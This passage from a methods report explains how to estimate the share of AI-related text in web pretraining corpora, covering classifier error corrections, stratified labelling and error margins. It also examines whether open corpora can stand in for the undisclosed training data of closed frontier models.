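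FastText falls between the two approaches. It scores words and word pairs, so it can combine hundreds of weak clues that nobody would put on a keyword list. But it has almost no information about word order beyond neighbouring words. For example, "The robot saved the crew from the captain" and "The captain saved the crew from the robot" contain the same words and almost the same pairs. FastText could therefore be good at finding documents mainly about AI but poor at judging how the AI behaves.

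Classifiers go out of date, as keyword lists do. One trained on DCLM, for example, had very few pages about ChatGPT in its training data. Such gaps are harder to spot than chatbot names missing from a keyword list, because researchers have to label newer documents to find them.

A large model run on a random sample is therefore a sensible way to count depictions of AI, or an encoder if the sample would have to be very large, with a keyword list as a check. The most informative documents to read are those that only one method flags. For example, if most of a hundred documents flagged only by the classifier are stories about unnamed machines, the classifier has found depictions that the keyword list could not, but if most are reports of software faults, it needs better training examples.

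## Turning flagged documents into an estimate with an error margin

Suppose 0.1% of a corpus's documents depict how an AI behaves, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%. In a million documents, 1,000 contain such depictions, and the classifier flags 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which adds 9,990 false matches. In total, it flags 1.09% of the documents, about eleven times the true share.

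The error is this large because the category is rare. If 30% of the documents depicted an AI, the same classifier would flag 29.2%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by adding up the correct and the false positives:

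flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.00094 / 0.94, or 0.1%. The correction recovers the true share because the example assumes the researcher knows both error rates exactly. The table shows what happens when the researcher is slightly wrong about the specificity.

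| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Recall matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 95% would only raise the estimate to 0.12%.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes very many labels. With 1,000 labeled irrelevant documents, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the prevalence. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about a million labeled irrelevant documents.

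In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about −5% to 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because it was measured on only 32 people without HIV. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) notes that enlarging the samples used to measure the error rates sometimes reduces the variance. When a tool has scanned an entire corpus, those are the only samples that can still be enlarged.

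The correction often produces negative estimates, according to *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020). For instance, Zhu's revised keyword list flagged 0.43% of the whole forum, and correcting that share with the list's error rates on unusually difficult test posts gives a prevalence of −10%.

A negative result is clearly a mistake, but a wrong result can also look plausible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes such a case. Fiedler used language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions, and the graders' error rates on biology questions differed greatly between the two. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Similarly, applying error rates measured on DCLM to FineWeb could make text about AI appear to decline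 in FineWeb when it was increasing.

Fiedler recommends reporting the formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, with its own interval. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that flags relevant and irrelevant documents equally often. The closer it is to 0, the more the correction magnifies any error.

The error rates and the flagged share must also be measured in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated checker of chatbot conversations, describes its own correction as accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because it measured recall on patterns of error and the flagged share on conversation turns. Similarly, error rates for NarraBERT's three-sentence passages could not correct a share of whole documents.

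When a category is common, the correction may barely change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies it to security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, and the estimate rises only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged documents

A better method is to label a random sample of the flagged documents and another of the unflagged ones, then weight each sample's result by that group's share of the corpus. This doesn't require knowing recall or specificity. The figures below are invented, except the flagged share, which Tice and colleagues reported for their keyword list.

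| Group | Share of corpus | Labelled | About AI | Rate | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.3% | 400 | 120 | 30% | 2.79% |
| Unflagged | 90.7% | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.18% |

The estimated prevalence is 2.79% + 0.18%, or 2.97%, less than a third of the flagged share. The tool's recall is therefore 2.79 / 2.97, or 94%.

For the standard error, let *w* be a group's share of the corpus, *p* the rate found in its sample and *n* the number of documents labelled. The formula adds *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* for the two groups and takes the square root:

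√(0.093² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 400 + 0.907² × 0.002 × 0.998 / 2,000) = 0.0023

The standard error is 0.23 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 3.4%. A simple random sample of 2,400 documents would have a standard error of 0.35 points, and would need about 5,400 documents to match the precision of the two-group sample.

This method works even with a poor tool. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested it on 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. Their ten-word keyword filter flagged about 3.4% of the comments and caught 33% of the toxic ones. Sampling both flagged and unflagged comments still gives the right answer on average because people decide every label, though they have to read more when the tool is worse.

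The best way to divide the reading between flagged and unflagged documents depends on the purpose. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) gives the standard rule, which assigns labels in proportion to a group's size multiplied by how much its documents vary. In the invented example, this means labeling about 1,200 documents from each group, which gives a standard error of 0.17 points. But the 1,200 unflagged documents would include only two or three that the tool missed, too few to estimate recall precisely.

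Nobody knows the rates in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first. They also used a classifier's scores to divide the unflagged comments into several groups. In their simulations, the best combination halved the number of labels needed.

### When only a few documents are positive

The usual interval formula is unreliable when a sample has only four positive documents. It gives a range of almost exactly 0% to 0.40% for the unflagged group, although four positives would be very unlikely if the true rate were close to zero.

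Clopper and Pearson's exact method sets the upper limit at the rate where a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing four or fewer positives, and the lower limit at the rate where it would have a 2.5% chance of containing four or more. This gives a range of 0.05% to 0.51%. If the flagged part of the estimate stays fixed, the tool's recall could be anywhere from 86% to 98%.

Adding together the lower limits of both groups' exact 97.5% intervals, and likewise the upper limits, gives a cautious interval for the whole corpus of 2.4% to 3.8%, somewhat wider than the approximate one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes two alternatives to Clopper and Pearson's method, and reports that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed for their correction performs poorly.

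A sample with no positives is even easier to misread, because the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero. If a sample of 2,000 unflagged documents contains no positives, the rate among unflagged documents could still be as high as 0.15%. This limit is larger than the whole category in the earlier example, which makes up 0.1% of the corpus. The classifier in that example misses only one document in every 20,000 it leaves unflagged, so a sample of 2,000 would probably contain none. The researcher could say that the flagged documents contribute about 0.095%, but could not rule out a total of 0.24%.

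More sophisticated methods do not necessarily solve this. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which proposes a way to choose documents for labelling, reports that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events. A practical remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags more documents. Precision falls, but fewer relevant documents remain in the huge unflagged group, where they are hardest to find.

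### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a more general method for combining a tool's output with human labels:

estimate = average tool output for the corpus − average of (tool output − human label) for the labelled sample

The second average measures how far off the tool is, and subtracting it removes the bias. Survey statisticians already knew this method as the difference estimator. The tool can also output a probability instead of a yes or no, in which case a document with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a document.

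In the invented corpus, a random sample of 2,400 documents might contain 156 false flags and 4 missed documents. The tool then overcounts by 152 / 2,400, or 6.33%, and the estimate is 9.3% − 6.33%, again 2.97%.

However, the standard error is 0.51 points, larger than it would be using only the human labels, because each flag counts as a full document although only 30% of flagged documents are about AI. A tuned version multiplies the tool's output by the number that minimises the variance, here about 0.3.

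*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best estimate replaces each document's flag with the rate that people found among documents with the same flag. The two-group example did this by counting every flagged document as 0.3 and every unflagged one as 0.002. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is equivalent to this estimate in large samples. The paper also proves that even the untuned version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

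The table compares the methods on the invented corpus. Each uses 2,400 human labels and assumes that the tool has scanned every document.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 0.59 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 0.51 |
| Human labels only, random sample | 0.35 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, random sample | 0.30 |
| 400 flagged and 2,000 unflagged documents | 0.23 |
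| 1,200 flagged and 1,200 unflagged documents | 0.17 |

### Disagreement, websites, tokens and duplicates

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If two people label the 400 flagged documents, they might agree that 100 are about AI and disagree about 40 more. Counting only the 100 gives an estimate of 2.5%, and counting all 140 gives 3.4%. This range is as wide as the approximate sampling interval, and labelling more documents would not shrink it. Wei and colleagues' figure of 5.9% also depends on how disagreements are handled, since a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its ten or more annotators said it was. Requiring a larger share to agree would give a lower prevalence for the same comments.

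Labeling mistakes in the unflagged sample distort the estimate most. A reader who wrongly marks 0.5% of those documents as relevant would add 0.45 percentage points to the estimate. A second person should therefore check every positive in that sample and some of the negatives.

Clustering by website is a problem only if the researcher samples by website. A simple random sample of documents has the standard error that the formula gives, even if pages on the same site are alike. But suppose the 400 flagged documents are ten pages from each of 40 sites, and the labels within a site have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of

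1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 400 documents are worth only about 108 independent ones, and the standard error of the overall estimate rises from 0.23 to 0.42 points.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this without a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, draws 82 papers at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculates the estimate each time from all the reviews of the drawn papers. The spread of these estimates gives the interval. For a corpus, the researcher would draw whole websites in the same way.

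To estimate the share of tokens instead of documents, the researcher divides the tokens in relevant documents by the tokens in all labelled documents within each group, then weights each result by that group's share of the corpus's tokens and adds them. If the flagged documents hold 15% of all tokens, relevant documents might make up 36% of the tokens in the flagged sample and 0.1% in the unflagged one. The token share would then be 5.5%, compared with a document share of 2.97%. A bootstrap is the easiest way to get an interval, because the simple formula for standard errors ignores differences in document length.

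Another option is to pick random tokens from the corpus and label the document containing each one. A document's chance of being picked is then proportional to its length, so the share of picks that land in relevant documents directly estimates those documents' share of all tokens. Labelling only the paragraph around each token would instead estimate how much of the text is itself about AI, so a whole encyclopedia would not count as relevant because of one article on robots.

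To estimate the share of distinct documents, the researcher weights each sampled document by one divided by its number of copies in the corpus. If a labelled document also has a copy in the classifier's training data, the classifier will look more accurate on the sample than it is on the corpus, so the researcher should remove such copies before training.

### Crawls in which every flag is wrong

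For some questions, researchers can measure specificity on a million documents without labelling any of them. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* to estimate what share of web pages contain text that an AI wrote or edited. Using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, they estimated about 24% for August 2026. They studied text by AI rather than text about AI, but the statistical problem is the same.

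Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as controls. Language models wrote very little of the web in those years, so practically every page that a detector flags is a false positive. The team ran two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on 1.77 million English pages from these snapshots. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The team had set both to flag 1% of human-written text in a standard test set.

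| Pages from 2019–2021 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, on .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, on .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Both detectors made several times as many mistakes on real web pages as on the test set. The mistakes also differed by type of page. Open Pangram flagged .com pages more than twice as often as .edu pages, even among pages from before either had much AI-written text. The false positives tended to come from the same websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them.

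A few pages from those years may contain text from early models such as GPT-2. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the control pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Both detectors come from the same company, so the check is not fully independent, but it makes a large amount of early AI text unlikely.

The two main detectors both wrongly flagged only 5,278 of the 1.77 million pages, about as many as expected by chance. Counting only pages that both flag would cut the false-positive rate to 0.3%, but it would also miss more AI-written text.

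Control crawls can't be used to measure recall because they contain almost no text that an AI wrote or edited. Visokay and colleagues had to estimate recall on test sets instead, where Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English texts that an AI had written or edited. In their fitted model, recall + specificity − 1 for Binoculars was close to zero on web pages, about what random flagging would give, so the final estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. They also had to assume how the error rates changed after 2021, and their model allows for only a single shift, though the web may have changed more gradually.

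### Which AI terms have a control period

The same check works for an AI term if its AI meaning began on a known date and the corpus includes text from before that date. FineWeb is suitable because its snapshots go back to 2013.

| Term | Control snapshots | What the matches mean there |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" | Before 30 November 2022 | Almost no matches expected |
| "Claude", "Gemini" | Before 2022 | People, star signs, space missions |
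| "transformer" | Before June 2017 | Electrical devices, toy robots |
| "LLM" | Before about 2018 | Mostly law degrees |
| "robot", "Skynet", "artificial intelligence" | None | The AI meaning is older than the web |

For example, if "Gemini" appears in 300 of every million documents from 2021, before Google gave its AI models that name, and in 500 of every million from 2024, about 200 of the 500 probably refer to the models. This assumes that the word's other meanings are as common as before. Counting another star sign, such as Capricorn, in both years would help to check that.

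The method could therefore measure the specificity of a keyword list for chatbots very precisely. For a list meant to find depictions of how an AI behaves, researchers have to label documents instead, because stories about thinking machines have been on the web from the beginning.

### What a published count should state

To repeat a count, a reader needs more than the percentage and the name of the corpus. The examples in this table continue with the same invented count.

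| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, version and snapshots; duplicates kept |
| Definition | "Mainly about AI", with the full labelling instructions |
| Unit | Share of documents, with only English documents in the total |
| Tool | The keyword list and matching rules, or the classifier and its threshold |
| Sampling | Random documents from the flagged and unflagged groups |
| Raw counts | 9.3% flagged; 120 of 400 flagged and 4 of 2,000 unflagged documents positive |
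| Labelling | Two people, how often they agreed, and who settled disagreements |
| Interval | 2.4% to 3.8%, from exact 97.5% intervals for each group |
| Data | Identifiers, text and labels for all 2,400 documents |

The raw counts let anyone recalculate the estimate, the recall and the interval. Publishing the labelled documents also lets another team relabel the same 2,400 under a different definition and get a new estimate without scanning the corpus again.

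## Whether open corpora can stand in for undisclosed training data

A careful count in DCLM gives the share of AI text in DCLM. Most people who want such a number are more interested in the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose training data OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. To say anything about those models, a researcher has to argue from an open corpus to a closed one:

1. The developers of frontier models train on much the same web pages as the makers of open corpora.
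2. Their filters leave the share of AI text in those pages roughly unchanged.
3. Their other sources, such as books, code and synthetic text, do not change the overall share much.
4. The share of AI text in an open corpus is therefore close to the share in a closed one.

The first three steps are claims about what companies do with their data, and companies disclose very little about that.

### What companies disclose

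Meta has disclosed less about its training data over time. In 2023, it gave a share for every source used to train its first LLaMA model. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of the data came from two web sources, Common Crawl and C4, and 4.5% each from code, Wikipedia and books. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave shares only by subject: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

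Other companies have become more secretive too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment from Stanford, reports that the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index added new indicators and companies that year, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

The best recent source is the public summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish for general-purpose models. Enforcement began in August 2026. Companies fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table compares two of these summaries: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for its flagship model, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training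 Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Latest data | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Public web dataset | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Company's own crawl | GPTBot, 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Books | No mention | "Acquired physical texts" |
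| Conversations | From ChatGPT and Codex users | From Claude users and Anthropic's staff |
| Synthetic text | From GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and other models | From language models, some unreleased |
| Share of each source | Not given | Not given |

The last row is the main obstacle. The form would look the same whether Common Crawl supplied a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's text or nine tenths. But the form requires companies to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the text they took from public datasets. OpenAI names only Common Crawl, so every other public dataset should make up no more than 3% of that text, but this puts no limit on the amount of private data.

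The sizes are just as vague, because the top option on the form is "more than 10 trillion tokens". *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, and that option would cover both.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collects and grades companies' public summaries of their training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that most companies name Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled. The lab has since found 80 summaries. On its page *GPAI Training Transparency*, it gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

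The best grades went to models from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, groups that are much more open about their data. This creates a selection problem for anyone using documented models as a guide to secret ones, because a developer that can publish all its training data has probably avoided the licensed archives, private books and user conversations that make closed corpora different.

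### The same web pages

The shared use of Common Crawl is good evidence that open and closed corpora overlap. DCLM, FineWeb and most of Dolma come from it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they use it. A page about Skynet or HAL 9000 on a well-known site has probably been available for all of these corpora.

Google may be an exception. Marie Haynes, a search consultant who went through the documents from a US antitrust case against Google, reports that most of the training data for the company's AI comes from its own Google Common Corpus. Google has crawled the web for its search engine since the 1990s and can collect pages that Common Crawl misses. But a larger crawl does not necessarily have a different share of text about AI. If Google's corpus had ten times as many pages as Common Crawl on every subject, the share would be the same.

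Extra or missing pages change the share of AI-related documents only if they differ in subject from the rest, and opt-outs could cause such a difference. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell a crawler not to collect their pages for AI training. OpenAI says it applies these instructions to public datasets as well as to its own crawl. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, today could disappear from OpenAI's copy of Common Crawl, including its articles from 2015. DCLM's data ends in 2022, before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so its makers had no such instructions to follow.

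These removals can be large. Google's *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), a draft planning document that became a court exhibit, estimates that filtering removed what appears to be 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (the scan is hard to read) from one set of pages, apparently because the sites had opted out. If newspapers opt out more often than company blogs, a closed corpus will have fewer critical reports on AI and relatively more marketing. OpenAI also has partnerships that can include access to archives, so it may regain some of the newspapers it loses through opt-outs.

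The largest known difference is how recent the text is. GPT-6 Astra's crawled pages run to May 2026, nearly a year and a half past the end of Dolma 3, the most recent of the main open corpora. Counts from open corpora therefore probably understate how much recent text about chatbots a closed corpus contains. Searching the unfiltered 2025 Common Crawl snapshots in infini-gram mini can narrow this gap for individual phrases.

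### The effect of filtering

Differences among open corpora make it doubtful that they can stand in for undisclosed training data. In Wettig and colleagues' comparison, DCLM's filter raised the share of creative writing and FineWeb-Edu's lowered it, so there is no reason to expect a closed team's filter to match either one.

Companies' descriptions of their filters suggest how their training data may differ from open corpora. In its Llama 3 report, Meta says it used a classifier to reduce subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment, which would include reviews of Terminator films. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists violent content among the material filtered from training data in some cases. A filter for violence might remove stories about killer robots and leave stories about helpful ones, which would change how the data portrays AI even if the number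 of AI-related documents hardly changed.

A company could also filter out AI text on purpose, as Tice and colleagues did in their experiment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its summary whether it does this. OpenAI says only that it filtered its data "for quality and safety", which may or may not include removing AI text. If a company removed every story about a deceptive AI, its training data would contain none, however many were counted in FineWeb.

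Companies deliberately add text about AI to their training data. Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's synthetic documents and stories about well-behaved AIs, and OpenAI has tested something similar. These additions can be a tiny share of the corpus. The 340 million tokens in OpenAI's test would make up less than 0.0034% of a corpus with more than 10 trillion. A count in an open corpus could therefore match the total amount of AI-related text in a company's training data almost exactly but miss these additions, which matter most because developers place them late in training, where Tice and colleagues found larger effects.

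### Books, code and synthetic text

Code is the easiest of the other sources to assess. Most code has nothing to do with AI characters or AI policy, so including it lowers the share of AI text. If AI text makes up 3% of everything else and none of the code, a mixture with 17% code, as in Llama 3, has an AI share of 2.5%. The error from ignoring code is therefore small compared with the effect of filters.

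Books matter more for depictions of AI. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an analysis by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in LLaMA's training set were fiction. Books supplied 4.5% of LLaMA's data, so fiction would have supplied about 1.5%, if novels are about as long as other books. If one novel in 20 had an AI character, those novels would make up 0.075% of the data. Web pages supplied 82% of the data, so if depictions of AI made up 0.1% of them, the web would contribute 0.082%. Adding the novels would then nearly double the total.

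Apart from the Pile, the main open corpora have too few modern novels to show this effect. Anthropic does not say how many physical texts it acquired or what they are, and a company that scanned mostly textbooks would have a very different mixture from one that scanned science fiction.

Synthetic text is the hardest source to judge. OpenAI says it uses internal and outside models to write examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other purposes. A model that rewrites a web page about gardening adds nothing about AI. But a synthetic conversation in which an assistant refuses to help with a cyberattack depicts an AI making a decision, and one in which the assistant solves an equation arguably does too.

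Real conversations raise the same question. Both companies train on some of their users' chats, and an AI is one of the two speakers in each. Suppose depictions of AI make up 0.1% of the web and conversations make up 5% of a closed corpus. If every conversation counts as a depiction, the closed share is about 50 times the open one, but if none does, the conversations barely change the closed share. Anyone publishing a comparison would therefore have to state whether they counted conversations as depictions.

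The European summaries also don't separate the stages of training. Anthropic's description of its text data includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. This data is probably a small part of the total, but Šekrst found stock phrases about being an AI thousands of times more often in OLMo 2's post-training data than in an open pretraining corpus. She points out that such a trace applies only to one model's pipeline, and that researchers can't repeat it for frontier models because the developers don't release the separate stages.

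### Repetition of favoured sources

A closed corpus could contain the same documents as an open one, and text about AI could still make up a different share of the training data, because developers give sources different weights. Many choose these weights by training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict a good mixture for the large model.

*LinMix* (2026), which proposes a method for this, notes that raising a source far above its natural share means repeating its text, and that the benefit falls after a few passes. If machine-learning papers make up 1% of a corpus and the developer uses them four times and everything else once, their share rises to 4/103, or 3.9%. The developer might accept a few more passes, but would gain little from a hundred.

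This limit is weaker when a developer has more text than it needs. If the corpus has 100 trillion tokens and the training run uses 20 trillion, the developer can use all of the papers once and discard most of the rest. The papers then make up 5% of the training text. Companies with large private crawls have this option, so outsiders can't work out an upper limit for a source's weight.

### Inferring a mixture from the tokenizer

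A researcher can try to infer the training mixture from what a company has released, rather than assume one. Hayase and colleagues use the tokenizer, which many companies publish so customers can estimate the cost of a query.

The method works because of how developers build most tokenizers. A program starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in some sample text and merges it into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer includes the merges in order, and the order depends on the sample text.

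An invented example has a sample of English and code, with these frequencies per 1,000 characters.

| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" followed by "h" | 30 | 5 |
| Semicolon followed by a line break | 1 | 21 |
| Two spaces | 0 | 14 |

Let *c* be the share of code. If the tokenizer's first merge is the semicolon and line break, that pair must have been more common than "th":

1 × (1 − *c*) + 21*c* > 30 × (1 − *c*) + 5*c*

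This is true only if *c* is above 64%. If the next merge is "th", that pair must have been more common than two spaces, so 30 × (1 − *c*) + 5*c* > 14*c*, which puts *c* below 77%. Together, the two merges put the share of code between 64% and 77%, and a real tokenizer gives thousands of such conditions. The researcher's example texts never match the developer's exactly, so some conditions conflict. Hayase and colleagues use linear programming to find the shares that violate the conditions least.

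They tested this on tokenizers they had trained themselves. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages. It was higher, about 1.3 points, for a mixture of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary. The error for the ten languages rose to 1.7 points when they estimated the frequencies from Wikipedia but had trained the tokenizers on web pages.

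The next table gives their estimates for three commercial tokenizers. The web share for Claude and the code share for Gemma are calculated from the other figures.

| Tokenizer | English web | Books | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 7% | 63% | 3% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 13% | 17% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma | 26% | 13% | 26% | 28% |

An open web corpus would be a poor stand-in for the models' training data if that data had the same mixtures as these tokenizer data, but companies can train a tokenizer and a model on different mixtures. Hayase and colleagues estimate that LLaMA's tokenizer was trained on 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, while Meta's published shares for the model's data are 4.5% books and 82% web pages. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books because books use more standard vocabulary.

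Developers also reuse tokenizers. The first OLMo model uses the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, an older open model, and that tokenizer was trained on the Pile. Applying the method to OLMo would recover the mixture of the Pile and reveal nothing about Dolma, the corpus Ai2 used to train OLMo. Anthropic has not released the tokenizer for Claude 3, so the Claude estimate in the table is for models from 2023.

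Tokenizer estimates work only for categories whose letter sequences differ, such as Hindi and Python, so even a perfect one would not measure text about AI. An essay on AI risk and one on tax policy use mostly the same English words, and the few terms that differ would affect only a handful of merges.

### Inferring a mixture from a model's output

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's training mixture from text the model writes. The researchers give the model neutral prompts, sort its responses into categories with a classifier and correct the totals for the classifier's known mistakes. This generalizes the Rogan–Gladen correction, which covers two categories. For more categories, they need to know how often the classifier mistakes each category for every other, and they solve for the mixture that best explains the results.

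The method's accuracy is 100% minus half the sum of the differences between the true and estimated shares. The method scored about 95% on the first LLaMA and OLMo models with six broad categories such as web pages and code. With the 17 narrower sources of the Pile, it scored between 62% and 66%, and with 87 programming languages only 30%.

For a stricter test, Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings on earlier OLMo models and then applied the method to Olmo 3.

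| Source | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.9% | 75.4% |
| Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Code | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| arXiv | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.3% |

The score was 86.4%, mostly because the estimate for web pages was very close. But the estimate for Wikipedia's share was about 200 times too high, and the estimate for books (presumably the academic PDFs in Dolma 3) was less than a third of the true figure.

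Assuming that Olmo 3 had the same data mixture as the first OLMo model would score 87.6%, slightly better than Luo and colleagues' method. Assuming it had OLMo 2's mixture would score 81.3%. These results modestly support using open corpora as stand-ins for undisclosed training data, at least for the shares of broad sources and for models by the same developer.

The closest available test of the method for text about AI is an experiment with toxic language. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on data in which they had replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens with toxic text. They estimated these shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates are in the right order, and an error of two or three percentage points would not matter for a large category such as web pages. But if text about AI makes up 1% of a corpus, the error would be larger than the share being measured. They also report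 no estimate for a model trained without added toxic text, so it is unclear what share the method would estimate for a category absent from the data.

Frontier models pose a further problem because the public can use most of them only after post-training, which Luo and colleagues warn can distort the results. A chatbot that has learned to introduce itself as an AI would probably mention AI more often than its pretraining data does, so this method would overestimate the amount of AI text in the corpus. Prompts can also distort the results. Switching from neutral to explanatory prompts cut the score for the first OLMo model from 94% to 23%.

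According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), methods like these should reveal the "rough profile" of a closed model's training data, such as its subjects and languages. That seems about right, but the share of text about AI is too fine a detail for either method to recover.

### How far off an open count could be

Because the shares are unknown, a researcher can instead ask how much they would have to vary to spoil the conclusion. Let *a* be the share of AI text in a closed corpus's web pages, *w* the share of its tokens that come from the web, and *r* the share of AI text in everything else. The overall share is

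*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

Suppose we estimate from an open corpus that *a* is 3%. The web might supply 40% to 80% of the closed corpus, and AI text might make up 0% to 5% of the rest. These ranges are invented but easy to replace.

| Web share of tokens | No AI text in the rest | 5% AI text in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The overall share is between 1.2% and 4.2%. If the rest of the corpus also had 3% AI text, the share would be 3% regardless of how much of the corpus came from the web. A researcher would therefore learn more from estimating how much AI text is in books and code than from finding the exact size of the web part.

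The table assumes that the company's filters left the share of AI text in web pages at 3%. Filters differ so much that a range of 1.5% to 6% would be safer. The range for the whole corpus then widens to 0.6–5.8%, almost a factor of ten.

For a rare category, the range is much wider. Suppose depictions of AI make up 0.1% of the web part and between 0% and 5% of the rest, depending on what the synthetic text contains and whether conversations count. The overall share could then be anywhere from 0.04% to 3.04%, a factor of 76. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from text that an open web corpus doesn't contain.

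The sampling error of the original count hardly matters here. An interval of 2.5% to 3.4% is useful for describing DCLM, but halving its width would barely narrow a range of 0.6% to 5.8%. For research mainly about closed models, finding out what books and synthetic conversations contain would help more than labelling more web pages.

### Treating Olmo 3 as if it were secret

Researchers could replace the invented ranges with measured ones by testing their predictions on models whose data is public. They would count AI text in DCLM and FineWeb, use the results to predict the share in Dolma 3 Mix, and then check the prediction by counting the AI text there. A large model could label random samples for both steps, so the work would cost very little apart from the human labels. Repeating the test with the Pile and the first Dolma would show how large the errors usually are.

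Errors in estimating one open corpus from another would probably be smaller than errors in estimating a closed model's training data, because open teams copy each other's sources and filters and none of them has a large archive of private conversations. A large error between open corpora would therefore be strong evidence against using them as stand-ins, while a small one would be weaker evidence in favour.

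### Claims that carry over to closed models

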